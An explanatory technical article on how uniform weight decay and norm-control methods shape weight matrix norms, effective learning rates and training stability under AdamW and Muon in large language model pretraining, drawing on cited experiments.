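# Uniform weight decay and targeted control of weight norms in large-model pretraining

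## What is weight decay, and how is the size of a weight matrix measured?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks in which the training algorithm multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, separately from the change meant to reduce the network's error. Stephen Hanson and Lorien Pratt described it in 1988, and it is now a standard part of pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Because the multiplier is the same for every weight, decay shrinks everything in a weight matrix in the same proportion. Several research groups have proposed narrower methods, which hold one chosen measure of a matrix's size near a set value and leave the rest alone. Comparing these methods with plain decay requires knowing what a training step does, what "size" can mean for a matrix, and which optimizers are in use.

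### Matrices, steps and schedules

A language model consists mostly of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector x, a list of n numbers, by a weight matrix W to produce Wx, a list of m numbers. W has m rows and n columns, and each row holds the incoming weights of one output neuron. These matrices are large. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters in total and passes vectors of 4,096 numbers between its layers.

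To train the model, a program runs a batch of text through it and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. It then computes the gradient g, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights: W ← W − ηg. More complex optimizers first turn the gradient into a different update u, then apply W ← W − ηu.

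The learning rate η changes over a run according to a schedule. Almost every schedule starts with warmup, a short period in which η rises from near zero to its peak. Under cosine decay, η then follows half a cosine wave down to a low value. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, it stays at the peak for most of the run and falls only near the end. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) uses a WSD schedule that holds the peak until 80% of the steps have passed, then falls linearly to zero. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) ends both its cosine and its WSD schedule at 10% of the peak.

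Production runs mix these recipes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash warms up its learning rate over 2,000 steps to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, holds it there for most of its 32 trillion tokens, and finishes with a cosine descent to a tenth of that. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Moonlight with a cosine descent until 5.2 trillion tokens, then raised the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and lowered it to zero over the last half-trillion tokens.

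### Decoupled decay and the L2 penalty

Modern pretraining uses the decoupled form of weight decay:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηu

The first term shrinks the existing weights, with the decay coefficient λ setting how strongly, and the second is the ordinary update. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's peak learning rate and its λ of 0.1, the product ηλ is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so each step removes 27 millionths of every weight. This shrinkage compounds. At that rate, a weight would lose half its value in about 25,700 steps without ordinary updates, and the whole run takes more than 400,000 steps at 75.5 million tokens per batch. Because η multiplies λ, shrinkage slows tenfold when the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, even though λ stays constant.

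Published weight decay coefficients are easy to misread because conventions for scaling λ differ. Loshchilov (2023) notes in *Weight Norm Control* that the original AdamW paper multiplied λ by the schedule alone, while most implementations also multiply it by the base learning rate. With a base rate of 10⁻³, a λ of 0.1 in most implementations is therefore 10⁻⁴ in the original notation.

Many software libraries long used the name "weight decay" for a different method, the L2 penalty, which adds (λ′/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the loss. The optimizer then processes the penalty's gradient, λ′W, together with the gradient g of the original loss. Plain SGD gives W − η(g + λ′W), which rearranges to (1 − ηλ′)W − ηg. The L2 penalty and weight decay are therefore equivalent for plain SGD.

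The equivalence fails once the optimizer rescales gradients entry by entry or averages them over time. Adam, the most common optimizer family in deep learning, divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01, and the penalty coefficient is 0.001. The penalty adds 0.001 to both gradients. After the division, its contribution is about 0.001 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks the second weight roughly a hundred times faster. Decoupled decay is applied without this division, so it shrinks both weights by the same fraction. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that no choice of λ′ restores the equivalence for an optimizer that rescales different coordinates differently. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that momentum,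 a running average of past gradients, is enough on its own to break the equivalence, because the penalty's gradient enters the average and affects later updates.

Loshchilov and Hutter also found that, on small image-recognition tasks, Adam with decoupled decay (AdamW) had a test error about 15% lower, in relative terms, than Adam with an L2 penalty, and its best λ depended much less on the learning rate. Their networks made between 100 and 1,800 passes over small datasets, whereas a large language model is trained in one run over trillions of tokens, so the result does little to explain why decay helps a language model. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests a reason for the difference that could also apply to language models. The equilibrium norm, the weight size at which growth and shrinkage balance, depends on the gradient's magnitude under Adam with an L2 penalty but not under AdamW.

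### Three measures of size

The simplest measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It does not depend on how the entries are arranged.

A row norm is the same calculation for a single row, so it measures the total strength of one neuron's incoming weights. The squared row norms add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input vector. The input vectors of length one form a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid, perhaps flattened in some directions. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of W, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. Every matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches it along perpendicular axes by the singular values on its diagonal, and U rotates the result (either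 rotation may include a reflection). The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm.

Two 2×2 matrices show how much these measures can differ. Let every entry of A be 1, and let B have √2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Row norms | √2 and √2 | √2 and √2 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 |
| Singular values | 2 and 0 | √2 and √2 |
| Spectral norm | 2 | √2 (about 1.41) |

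A and B have the same row norms and the same Frobenius norm, but they stretch inputs differently. A sends (1, 1) to (2, 2), doubling its length, and sends (1, −1) to zero, while B stretches every input by a factor of 1.41. They differ because A's rows point in the same direction and reinforce each other, whereas B's rows are perpendicular.

Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, turn this observation into an exact formula. The squared spectral norm equals the squared largest row norm times an alignment factor, which is 1 when the rows are perpendicular and rises as they line up. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for A and 2 × 1 = 2 for B, and the square roots are the spectral norms in the table.

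The gap is much larger at the width of a real model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of ones has row norms of 64 and a Frobenius norm of 4,096, and so does a matrix with 64 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The spectral norm is 4,096 for the first matrix and 64 for the second. The spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm, so fixing the Frobenius norm limits how much the matrix can stretch a vector, but at this width the limit can be 64 times the actual spectral norm. Fixing the spectral norm doesn't determine the Frobenius norm either. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and the rest zero has the same spectral norm as the identity matrix but a much smaller Frobenius norm.

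How much this matters for a trained model depends on how similar in size the singular values within each weight matrix are. One measure of this is the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, argue that when the stable rank is close to its maximum, constraining the Frobenius norm works much like constraining the spectral norm.

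### AdamW and Muon

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The update is u = m / (√v + ε), where the tiny ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so AdamW corrects for this in the early steps. It then applies decoupled decay and adds −ηu to the weights. DeepSeek sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. AdamW does all of this entry by entry, without using the matrix structure of the weights. The division gives the entries of the update a fairly predictable size. Their root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared entry) would be about 1 in theory, but Liu and colleagues usually found it between 0.2 and 0.4.

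Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), works on whole matrices. One step runs as follows.

1. Add the new gradient to a momentum matrix, M ← μM + G, typically with μ = 0.95.
2. Replace M = UΣVᵀ by O = UVᵀ. The singular directions stay as they were, and every nonzero singular value becomes 1.
3. Multiply O by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape.
4. Decay the weights and subtract η times the result.

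The second step keeps a few dominant directions from taking over the update. Computing singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by its Frobenius norm, which guarantees that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeatedly applies a polynomial that maps each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. These coefficients raise small singular values quickly, but the values do not converge to 1. For example, a value of exactly 1 becomes 0.70. According to lucaslingle's blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, the results lie roughly between 0.7 and 1.3 in practice. DeepSeek runs eight such iterations and then two more with gentler coefficients that bring the values to 1. It is doubtful that this precision is worthwhile, because when Liu and colleagues used ten iterations instead of five, the result was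 more accurate but the model was no better.

The factor in the third step is 0.2√max(m, n) in the version most relevant to large models. A full-rank O has min(m, n) singular values, all equal to 1, so its squared Frobenius norm is min(m, n). Dividing by the mn entries and taking the square root gives an RMS of 1/√max(m, n). Without the factor, larger matrices would therefore receive smaller updates per entry. Multiplying by √max(m, n) brings the RMS to 1, and multiplying by 0.2 lowers it to the bottom of AdamW's observed range. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the factor is 12.8.

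Liu and colleagues tested both parts of this choice on models of about 800 million parameters. When they scaled every matrix by the model's width, regardless of the matrix's shape, the feed-forward matrices, which were four times as long as they were wide, got updates of half the intended size. Validation loss was 2.812, compared with 2.789 with the shape-dependent factor. In a separate sweep of the target RMS, 0.2 and 0.4 gave similar losses of 3.325 and 3.314, while 0.05 and 0.8 gave clearly worse losses of 3.503 and 3.543. A target of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable choice within a range where the loss changes little. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports the same 0.2 for Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

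Muon can then reuse a learning rate and decay coefficient already tuned for AdamW. However, the same learning rate η can mean different step sizes in different papers, which causes some confusion. An older version of Muon, which Wen and colleagues also analyse, uses the factor max(1, √(m/n)), which is 1 for any square matrix. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the same η gives a step 12.8 times smaller in the older version.

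The Muon optimizer has spread quickly. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and notes that Muon reaches a given loss in fewer steps than AdamW, though each step takes more computation. Developers usually combine Muon with another optimizer. DeepSeek-V4, for example, uses AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer and the weights of the normalization layers.

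Training runs don't always apply weight decay to every parameter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies it to the normalization weights but not to biases or scaling factors. NanoGPT, a small public codebase that many experiments build on, also exempts the normalization weights, and Loshchilov got better results after doing the same.

### The size of the update and the size of the weights

Muon's second step fixes the spectral norm of each update, but this does not control the spectral norm of the weights. The weights are the sum of many updates, so their norm can be large even when each update is small.

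With DeepSeek's settings, one update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of 0.18 × 64 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.003. Wen and colleagues initialize weights randomly with a standard deviation of 1/64, which gives a matrix of that shape a starting spectral norm of about 2. If 10,000 updates all pointed in the same direction and nothing shrank the weights, the norm could reach about 33. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel and the norm would grow far less. The rule for a single step does not determine which of these happens.

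Weights do grow in real training runs. The original Muon had no weight decay, and when Liu and colleagues scaled it up, the weights and the layers' outputs grew beyond the range that the 16-bit number format bf16 represents with high precision, so they added decoupled decay. Lion and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, saying that Muon's geometry bounds the change in W at each step but leaves the size of W over the whole run as a separate problem. Weight decay is one blunt answer to that problem. Loshchilov describes it as the special case of norm control in which the target norm is zero.

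### Normalization layers and scale invariance

Because of normalization, the size of some matrices has no direct effect on what the network computes. RMSNorm, the usual kind of normalization in current language models, divides a vector by its own RMS and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the gain applies. If the output of a matrix W goes straight into such a layer, doubling W doubles the vector, but the division cancels the doubling and the loss does not change. A matrix is scale-invariant if L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c, where L is the loss. DeepSeek-V4 applies RMSNorm to each query vector just before attention, the operation that relates one token to others, so the matrix that produces the queries is almost exactly scale-invariant.

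Most matrices in a Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, are only approximately scale-invariant. Normalization usually comes before a linear layer, and the outputs of each block of layers are added to a running sum that later blocks read. Doubling one matrix that writes into this sum increases its block's contribution relative to the others, which changes the predictions. The next normalization would cancel the effect only if every contribution doubled together. Wen and colleagues therefore treat exact scale invariance as a local approximation.

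If a gain precedes W, doubling W and halving the gain leaves the function unchanged. Fixing the norm of W therefore doesn't limit what the network can represent, as long as the gain can change. Doubling W alone still changes the output.

If the loss is scale-invariant in W, rescaling W doesn't change it, so the gradient is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras, a plain SGD step therefore always makes W longer. AdamW and Muon reshape the gradient, so their updates are only approximately perpendicular to W. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* describes a modified AdamW by Aaron Defazio. The theory behind the method covers only layers that feed directly into a normalization layer, but Defazio applied it to every linear layer except the output layer, and the weight and gradient norms were still steadier than under AdamW.

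Shrinking a scale-invariant matrix doesn't change the function, so the textbook reason for penalizing large weights, that smaller weights make the function simpler, doesn't apply. Shrinking the matrix does make an update of a given length turn it further. An update of length 0.01 turns a matrix of norm 1 ten times as far as it turns a matrix of norm 10. How fast such a layer learns therefore depends on its effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the weight norm.

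## Why does weight decay shrink everything alike, and where do the weights settle?

### One factor for the whole matrix

A decay step replaces W with (1 − ηλ)W, which multiplies every entry by 1 − ηλ. Every singular value shrinks by the same factor, because if W = UΣVᵀ, then (1 − ηλ)W = U[(1 − ηλ)Σ]Vᵀ. The row norms, the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm therefore all fall by the same percentage, so the ratios between them, and hence the stable rank, do not change.

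The examples below use η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, so decay multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step. In a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1, one step reduces the larger by 0.001 and the smaller by 0.00001. Without other updates, both would halve in ln 2/(ηλ), or about 6,900 steps, leaving 5 and 0.05. The larger would still be 100 times the smaller, so decay alone cannot correct a matrix in which one direction has grown out of proportion. Decay also shrinks a component at the same rate whether or not it helps the model's predictions.

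Weight decay shrinks all the entries of a matrix alike, but developers often exempt some of a model's parameters. *Rotational Equilibrium* calls it common and good practice to decay only the weights and leave out biases and gains. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) points out that OLMo 2, a family of language models with public checkpoints, was instead trained with decay on the normalization gains but not on the input embedding table. In the one-billion-parameter model, the RMS entry of that table grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps, while the RMS entries of the decayed matrices levelled off.

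### Equal shrinkage, unequal results

Weights that decay at the same rate can end up with very different sizes because they receive different updates. In a simple example, a single weight w receives updates u of size 1, and each step computes w ← 0.9999w − 0.001u.

If u is −1 at every step, the weight gains 0.001 per step and loses 0.0001w. The gain and loss are equal when w = 10, or 1/λ in general.

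If u is instead +1 or −1 at random, w averages zero, and its typical size is the square root of the average of w². Each step multiplies that average by (1 − ηλ)² and adds η². The shrinkage and the addition balance when 2ηλw² ≈ η², which gives a typical size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.07. The steadily pushed weight ends up about 140 times as large as the randomly pushed one, even though both have the same decay.

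Once the starting value has faded, the weight w equals −η times the sum of all past updates, each multiplied by (1 − ηλ) once for every step since it arrived. An update from 6,900 steps ago counts half as much as a new one, and the multipliers add up to 1/(ηλ) = 10,000. Updates that agree therefore build up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, while random ones mostly cancel. Decay shrinks all components by the same factor at each step, but over a long run the components that the gradients push consistently end up larger.

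Most weights receive both signal and noise. Under AdamW, a weight whose mean gradient is only 1% of its RMS gets an average update of about 0.01. The weight therefore drifts towards 0.01/λ = 0.1, which exceeds the noise level of 0.07. The drift target equals the noise level when the average update is √(ηλ/2), or 0.7% of full size.

In practice, the push does not stay constant for tens of thousands of steps, because the gradient changes as the weight moves and usually fades or reverses long before the weight reaches 10. The value 1/λ is therefore better read as a ceiling, and Muon has a corresponding one for the spectral norm of a whole matrix. Real weights can be far below 1/λ. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that between steps 70,000 and 300,000, the attention and feed-forward matrices of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 were at 0.80 to 0.98 times the random prediction of √(η/2λ). That prediction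 is 0.044 for this run, so the weights were more than 200 times below the ceiling.

How often a weight receives a gradient also affects where it settles. Nakatsuka and Kubo simulated 4,000 weights under Adam with decoupled decay, using pure noise as gradients. Weights that received a gradient at every step settled at 0.98 times √(η/2λ), while those that received one in only 1% of steps settled at 0.50 times that value. The same pattern appeared in the small language models they trained with a decayed embedding table. Rows for frequent tokens settled at 0.96 to 0.99 times √(η/2λ), rows for rare tokens settled at 0.36 times that value, and rows for tokens that never appeared shrank to zero.

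### The equilibrium norm

The random-weight calculation also works for a whole matrix. Let U be the Frobenius norm of the update u. Squaring both sides of the update rule gives

‖W_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² − 2η(1 − ηλ)⟨W, u⟩ + η²U²

where ⟨W, u⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the updates have zero mean and are independent of one another, the middle term averages to zero. At equilibrium the norm has the same value R before and after the step, so

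R²[1 − (1 − ηλ)²] = η²U²

The bracket equals 2ηλ − η²λ². The last term is negligible when ηλ is small, which leaves

R ≈ U√(η/2λ)

A geometric argument gives the same answer. An update of length ηU perpendicular to W lengthens W by about η²U²/(2R), while decay shortens it by ηλR. As W gets longer, the growth weakens and the shrinkage strengthens, so the norm returns to R from either side. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Kosson and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the resulting norm is determined by the learning rate and the decay coefficient and is not something the model has learned.

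For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix under the version of Muon with the 0.2√max(m, n) factor, U is about 819, and R is about 58 if momentum is ignored. A random initialization with standard deviation 1/64 gives a norm of 64, so the matrix would start near its equilibrium. From any other starting norm, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value closes by 63% every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps in this example. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's peak learning rate and decay coefficient, it is about 18,500 steps, a small part of the whole run.

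### The angular step and the effective learning rate

A perpendicular step of length ηU turns a matrix of norm R by about ηU/R radians. Substituting the equilibrium norm gives

angular step ≈ ηU / (U√(η/2λ)) = √(2ηλ)

In the running example, this is 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees, per step. The update norm U cancels because an optimizer that produces larger updates also produces a proportionally larger matrix, which turns no faster. At equilibrium, the learning rate and the decay coefficient together determine how fast every matrix turns, whatever its shape.

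The effective learning rate, η/‖W‖, is the angular step divided by the update norm U. At equilibrium it equals √(2ηλ)/U, so stronger decay *raises* the effective learning rate by making the weights smaller. This result goes back to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017), which notes that it contradicts the usual intuition that regularization makes a model more stable.

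For plain SGD, van Laarhoven instead defined the effective learning rate as η/‖W‖². Doubling a scale-invariant matrix halves its gradient, and SGD uses the gradient directly, so an update half as large turns a matrix twice as large by only a quarter of the angle. Because the update norm is proportional to 1/‖W‖, the updates and weight decay balance at a norm that grows as the fourth root of η/λ, not the square root. The angular step at equilibrium is still √(2ηλ).

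Without decay, the norm of a scale-invariant matrix keeps growing and its effective learning rate keeps falling. Van Laarhoven used this to explain why an L2 penalty helps normalized networks even though it cannot make their functions simpler. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports measurements that fit this explanation in networks with batch normalization, an older kind of normalization layer. Weight growth alone cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, the rate stayed roughly constant within each stage of the schedule.

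Van Laarhoven's derivation assumed that training had converged, so the average gradient was zero. In *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2021), Wan, Zhu and colleagues objected that with no gradient, nothing would offset the decay. The objection is slightly unfair, since the gradients in van Laarhoven's model are still noisy, but Wan and Zhu's proof doesn't need convergence. It mainly requires that the gradient's size, after correcting for the weight norm, changes slowly and stays away from zero. The norm then approaches its equilibrium geometrically, at a rate that depends on ηλ, and can reach it long before the loss stops falling. Their measurements on large image-recognition networks agreed with the predicted norms and angles.

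*Rotational Equilibrium*, by Atli Kosson, Bettina Messmer and Martin Jaggi, extended the analysis to AdamW and other optimizers, and to individual neurons as well as whole layers. It also tested whether it matters that layers turn at similar speeds. In a small image classifier, the layers turned at similar rates under the best AdamW settings, but their rates differed by a factor of about 30 under Adam with an L2 penalty. Forcing the layers to turn at equal rates roughly closed the accuracy gap of about half a percentage point between the two methods. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), Aaron Defazio used a different derivation to reach a similar conjecture, that much of AdamW's advantage comes from driving layers to a uniform ratio.

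### What momentum changes

Momentum makes successive updates similar, so they are no longer independent. The effect on the norm and the angle depends on how the optimizer uses momentum.

AdamW averages recent gradients. If the gradients are random, averaging multiplies the size of each update by √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), which is 0.23 for β₁ = 0.9. This fits the update sizes that Liu and colleagues observed for AdamW. Averaging also makes successive updates point in similar directions, so they add up more effectively. The two effects cancel in the equilibrium norm but not in the angular step, which falls to 0.23 times its value without averaging, or 0.0032 radians in the running example. The smaller angle per step doesn't mean slower movement overall, because consecutive turns reinforce each other.

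Muon fixes the size of each update after applying momentum, so averaging cannot shrink it, and momentum acts only by correlating successive updates. This correlation raises the equilibrium norm by a factor k and lowers the angular step by the same factor. The analysis by Wen and colleagues implies that k is at most √((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)), or about 6.2 for μ = 0.95, so the norm of 58 calculated above could be as high as about 360. For SGD, Wan and colleagues derived a milder effect on the angular step and showed that momentum of 0.9 speeds up the approach to equilibrium tenfold.

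| Optimizer, with momentum coefficient β | Equilibrium norm of an m × n matrix | Angular step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4) | √(2ηλ) / √(1 + β) |
| AdamW | √(mn) × √(η/2λ) | √(2ηλ) × √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) |
| Muon with the 0.2√max(m, n) factor | k × 0.2√(mn) × √(η/2λ) | √(2ηλ) / k |

### Where the random model breaks down

The formulas for AdamW and Muon rest on strong assumptions. Wen and colleagues assume that η and λ are constant and that training has run long enough for the starting weights to stop mattering. They also assume that the gradients are pure noise, equally strong in every direction and unrelated from one step to the next. They call the model deliberately idealized, since a network could learn nothing from gradients that were only noise.

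*Rotational Equilibrium* defends the noise assumption for ordinary batch sizes. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient but not the signal, and the two are about equal at the critical batch size. Well below that size, noise dominates and training looks like a random walk over short stretches. The approximation should get worse as batches approach the critical size.

Even a weak signal can matter if it consistently points outward, lengthening the matrix. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, give a formula that covers this case. Let c be the cosine of the angle between W and the change that the optimizer makes to it, with c positive when the change points outward. Then

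R ≈ U(c + √(c² + 2ηλ)) / (2λ)

When c = 0, the norm is U√(η/2λ), the matrix version of the result for the randomly pushed weight. When c = 1, it is U/λ, which matches the steadily pushed weight. The change between these two behaviours happens around c = √(2ηλ). In the running example, that is only 0.014, or an angle of 89.2 degrees, less than one degree from perpendicular. Well above this threshold, the norm is about cU/λ and the angular step falls to about ηλ/c.

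Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with 17.65 million parameters. They changed how training computed the gradient through the query normalization, but not the forward pass. This pushed the query matrices outward. The average c rose from 0.033 to 0.200, the final norm rose from 8.6 to 36.5, and the angular step fell by about half. From the middle of training onward, the formula predicted the larger norm to within 10%.

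The ordinary runs' value of 0.033 is already above 0.022, the threshold for their settings at the peak learning rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this value to Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling, but momentum may be enough to explain it. The current update resembles recent ones, which are already part of W, so it points slightly outward. Wen and colleagues' formula gives about 0.045 for this effect at the peak learning rate, and less as the rate falls.

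A further run by Zhang and colleagues suggests that slower turning doesn't necessarily make training worse. They kept only the part of the altered gradient that lengthens the query matrices. The norm still grew 3.5-fold and the angular step still fell by about half, but the test loss was indistinguishable from that of the ordinary runs. The run tested only one type of matrix in a small model, so it doesn't show that slowing every matrix would be harmless.

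The random model is least reliable early in training, when the gradients are most consistent. According to *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026), consistent signal accounted for 88–94% of the early growth in weight size in Pythia-70M, a small public language model. That run used a λ of only 0.01, so the weights also adjusted slowly and lagged behind their moving equilibrium. The OLMo 2 matrices, trained with ten times that λ and for many more steps, were much closer to the random model's prediction. *Rotational Equilibrium* reports a small but persistent outward pull in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which partly offset the decay, but the predictions remained reasonable.

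A learning-rate schedule changes the equilibrium norm during training, because that norm scales with √η. In a 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run by Wen and colleagues, the norms of the attention matrices rose during warmup and fell as the learning rate decayed, as the theory predicts. But the weights can only shrink at a rate of ηλ, which falls with the learning rate. In the small image classifiers trained in *Rotational Equilibrium*, the equilibrium norm eventually fell faster than the weights could shrink.

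Because the norm lags behind changes in the learning rate η, the same schedule can reduce the angular step by different amounts in a short run and a long one. If η falls tenfold and the norm has time to adjust, the angular step falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the norm has not moved, the angular step falls by a factor of 10. AdamC, Defazio's modification of AdamW, avoids this discrepancy by making λ proportional to the scheduled learning rate. As *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* explains, this keeps the equilibrium norm constant, so the angular step falls in proportion to η.

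### Changing both settings while holding their product fixed

The theory is easy to test by doubling η and halving λ. This leaves ηλ unchanged, so the angular step should stay the same and training should proceed much as before. The equilibrium norm should double, because it depends on η/λ, which quadruples.

Wen and colleagues ran AdamW with (η, λ) = (0.002, 0.2) and then with (0.004, 0.1), so ηλ was 0.0004 in both runs. The training loss curves nearly overlapped, even though the norms of the query and key matrices in the ninth layer were roughly twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate. This is good evidence that absolute weight size mattered little there, but it comes from one pair of settings that differ only by a factor of two. Query and key matrices are also a favourable case for this claim, because they are almost exactly scale-invariant in these models.

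In a wider sweep, *Rotational Equilibrium* trained a small image classifier with many combinations of η and λ, all with the product 0.0005, and the accuracy still varied considerably. One reason is that biases and gains had no decay. Their step size depends on η alone, so a high learning rate with weak decay changed them too quickly, while a low learning rate with strong decay barely changed them. The combinations also differed in how long the weights took to reach equilibrium and how fast they rotated before then.

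The same distinction explains why AdamW's best λ depended little on the learning rate in Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments. In their original notation, λ alone determines how far the weight matrices rotate per step at equilibrium, and the learning rate determines the step size of the parameters that are not decayed.

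## What does uniform decay do for pretraining, and what are its side effects?

### Why pretraining uses weight decay

Developers keep weight decay in pretraining because it usually lowers the final loss and makes training in low-precision number formats more stable. The classical purpose of decay is to stop a model from memorizing its training data, which is a smaller concern for a language model that sees most of its text only once. Even so, GPT-3's developers wrote in 2020 that they used decay for "a small amount of regularization".

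D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 50,000 steps on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Even without decay, the loss on new text was almost the same as the training loss, so there was little memorization to prevent. Yet runs with a λ of 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower *training* loss than the run without decay, whereas a classical regularizer would normally raise it. An L2 penalty gave the same improvement, and SGD with momentum showed a similar one, so the effect requires neither decoupling nor Adam.

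They attributed the gain to the effective learning rate. To test this, they recorded η/‖W‖ throughout the runs with decay, then trained without decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced those values. In 32-bit precision, the loss curves matched throughout training. So in this small model, a different learning-rate schedule could reproduce decay's full effect on the loss.

The same substitution failed with bf16 numbers, and the runs without decay diverged partway through. The bf16 format stores only 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. Neighbouring bf16 values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 1/2 apart between 64 and 128, so larger numbers have larger rounding errors. In a separate test with longer text passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bf16 runs without decay diverged. Adding decay or lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented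 this, but the lower rate slowed training. These experiments were small, but Liu and colleagues added decay to Muon for a similar reason.

Muon's fixed update size is another reason to limit the norm. In the worst case, every update points outward, so the norm grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and each step's length relative to the weights falls as 1/t. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, add up these relative steps. Without decay, the second half of a long run adds only about ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, however long the run is. With decay, the norm stays bounded and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Real runs are much less extreme because most updates do not point straight outward, and Glentis and colleagues found a smaller difference in actual pretraining.

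The benefit depends on the decay coefficient, λ. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with a range of values. Values below 0.1 barely affected the pretraining loss, and a value of 10 made it much worse. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best values were between 0.5 and 1.0. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0. The usual default of 0.1 can therefore be too low for a short run and about right for a longer one.

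Decay can also reduce overfitting a little in pretraining. In the same experiments, the gap between validation and training loss narrowed steadily as λ increased for OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Reduced overfitting is not the main source of decay's benefit in the GPT-2 experiments, however.

### A slower start

A run with decay often has a higher loss than one without it for much of training. Liu and colleagues used Muon with and without decay to train an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. On their loss plot, the run with decay had a loss 0.023 higher than the run without it at step 24,000, but 0.017 lower by step 66,000.

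This pattern also appears with AdamW. D'Angelo and colleagues observed it, and DeepMind's Chinchilla team had reported in 2022 that decay improved AdamW's training loss only after about 80% of the steps. Wen and colleagues found that decay gave a higher loss at first and a lower one at the end, which they attribute to the larger effective learning rate that decay maintains.

In these runs, the slow start did not harm the final loss. But it can mislead a developer who judges settings from the first third of a run, because the ranking may later reverse. Deciding whether to omit decay from a run planned for only 24,000 steps would require a separate short run with a complete schedule. Such a run would lower its learning rate before stopping, whereas the long run was still near the middle of its schedule at that step.

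### Weights shrink as the learning rate falls

The equilibrium norm under AdamW and Muon scales with √η, so a 100-fold fall in the learning rate lowers it tenfold, but the weights may not have time to follow. In the running example, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a 63% adjustment takes 5,000 steps, but at a learning rate 100 times lower it takes 500,000. Suppose η falls linearly from 0.001 to 0.00001 over 20,000 steps, averaging about 0.0005. Even if the ordinary updates added no length, decay would shrink the norm only to about e^(−0.0005 × 0.1 × 20,000), or 37%, of its starting value, while the equilibrium norm would fall to 10%.

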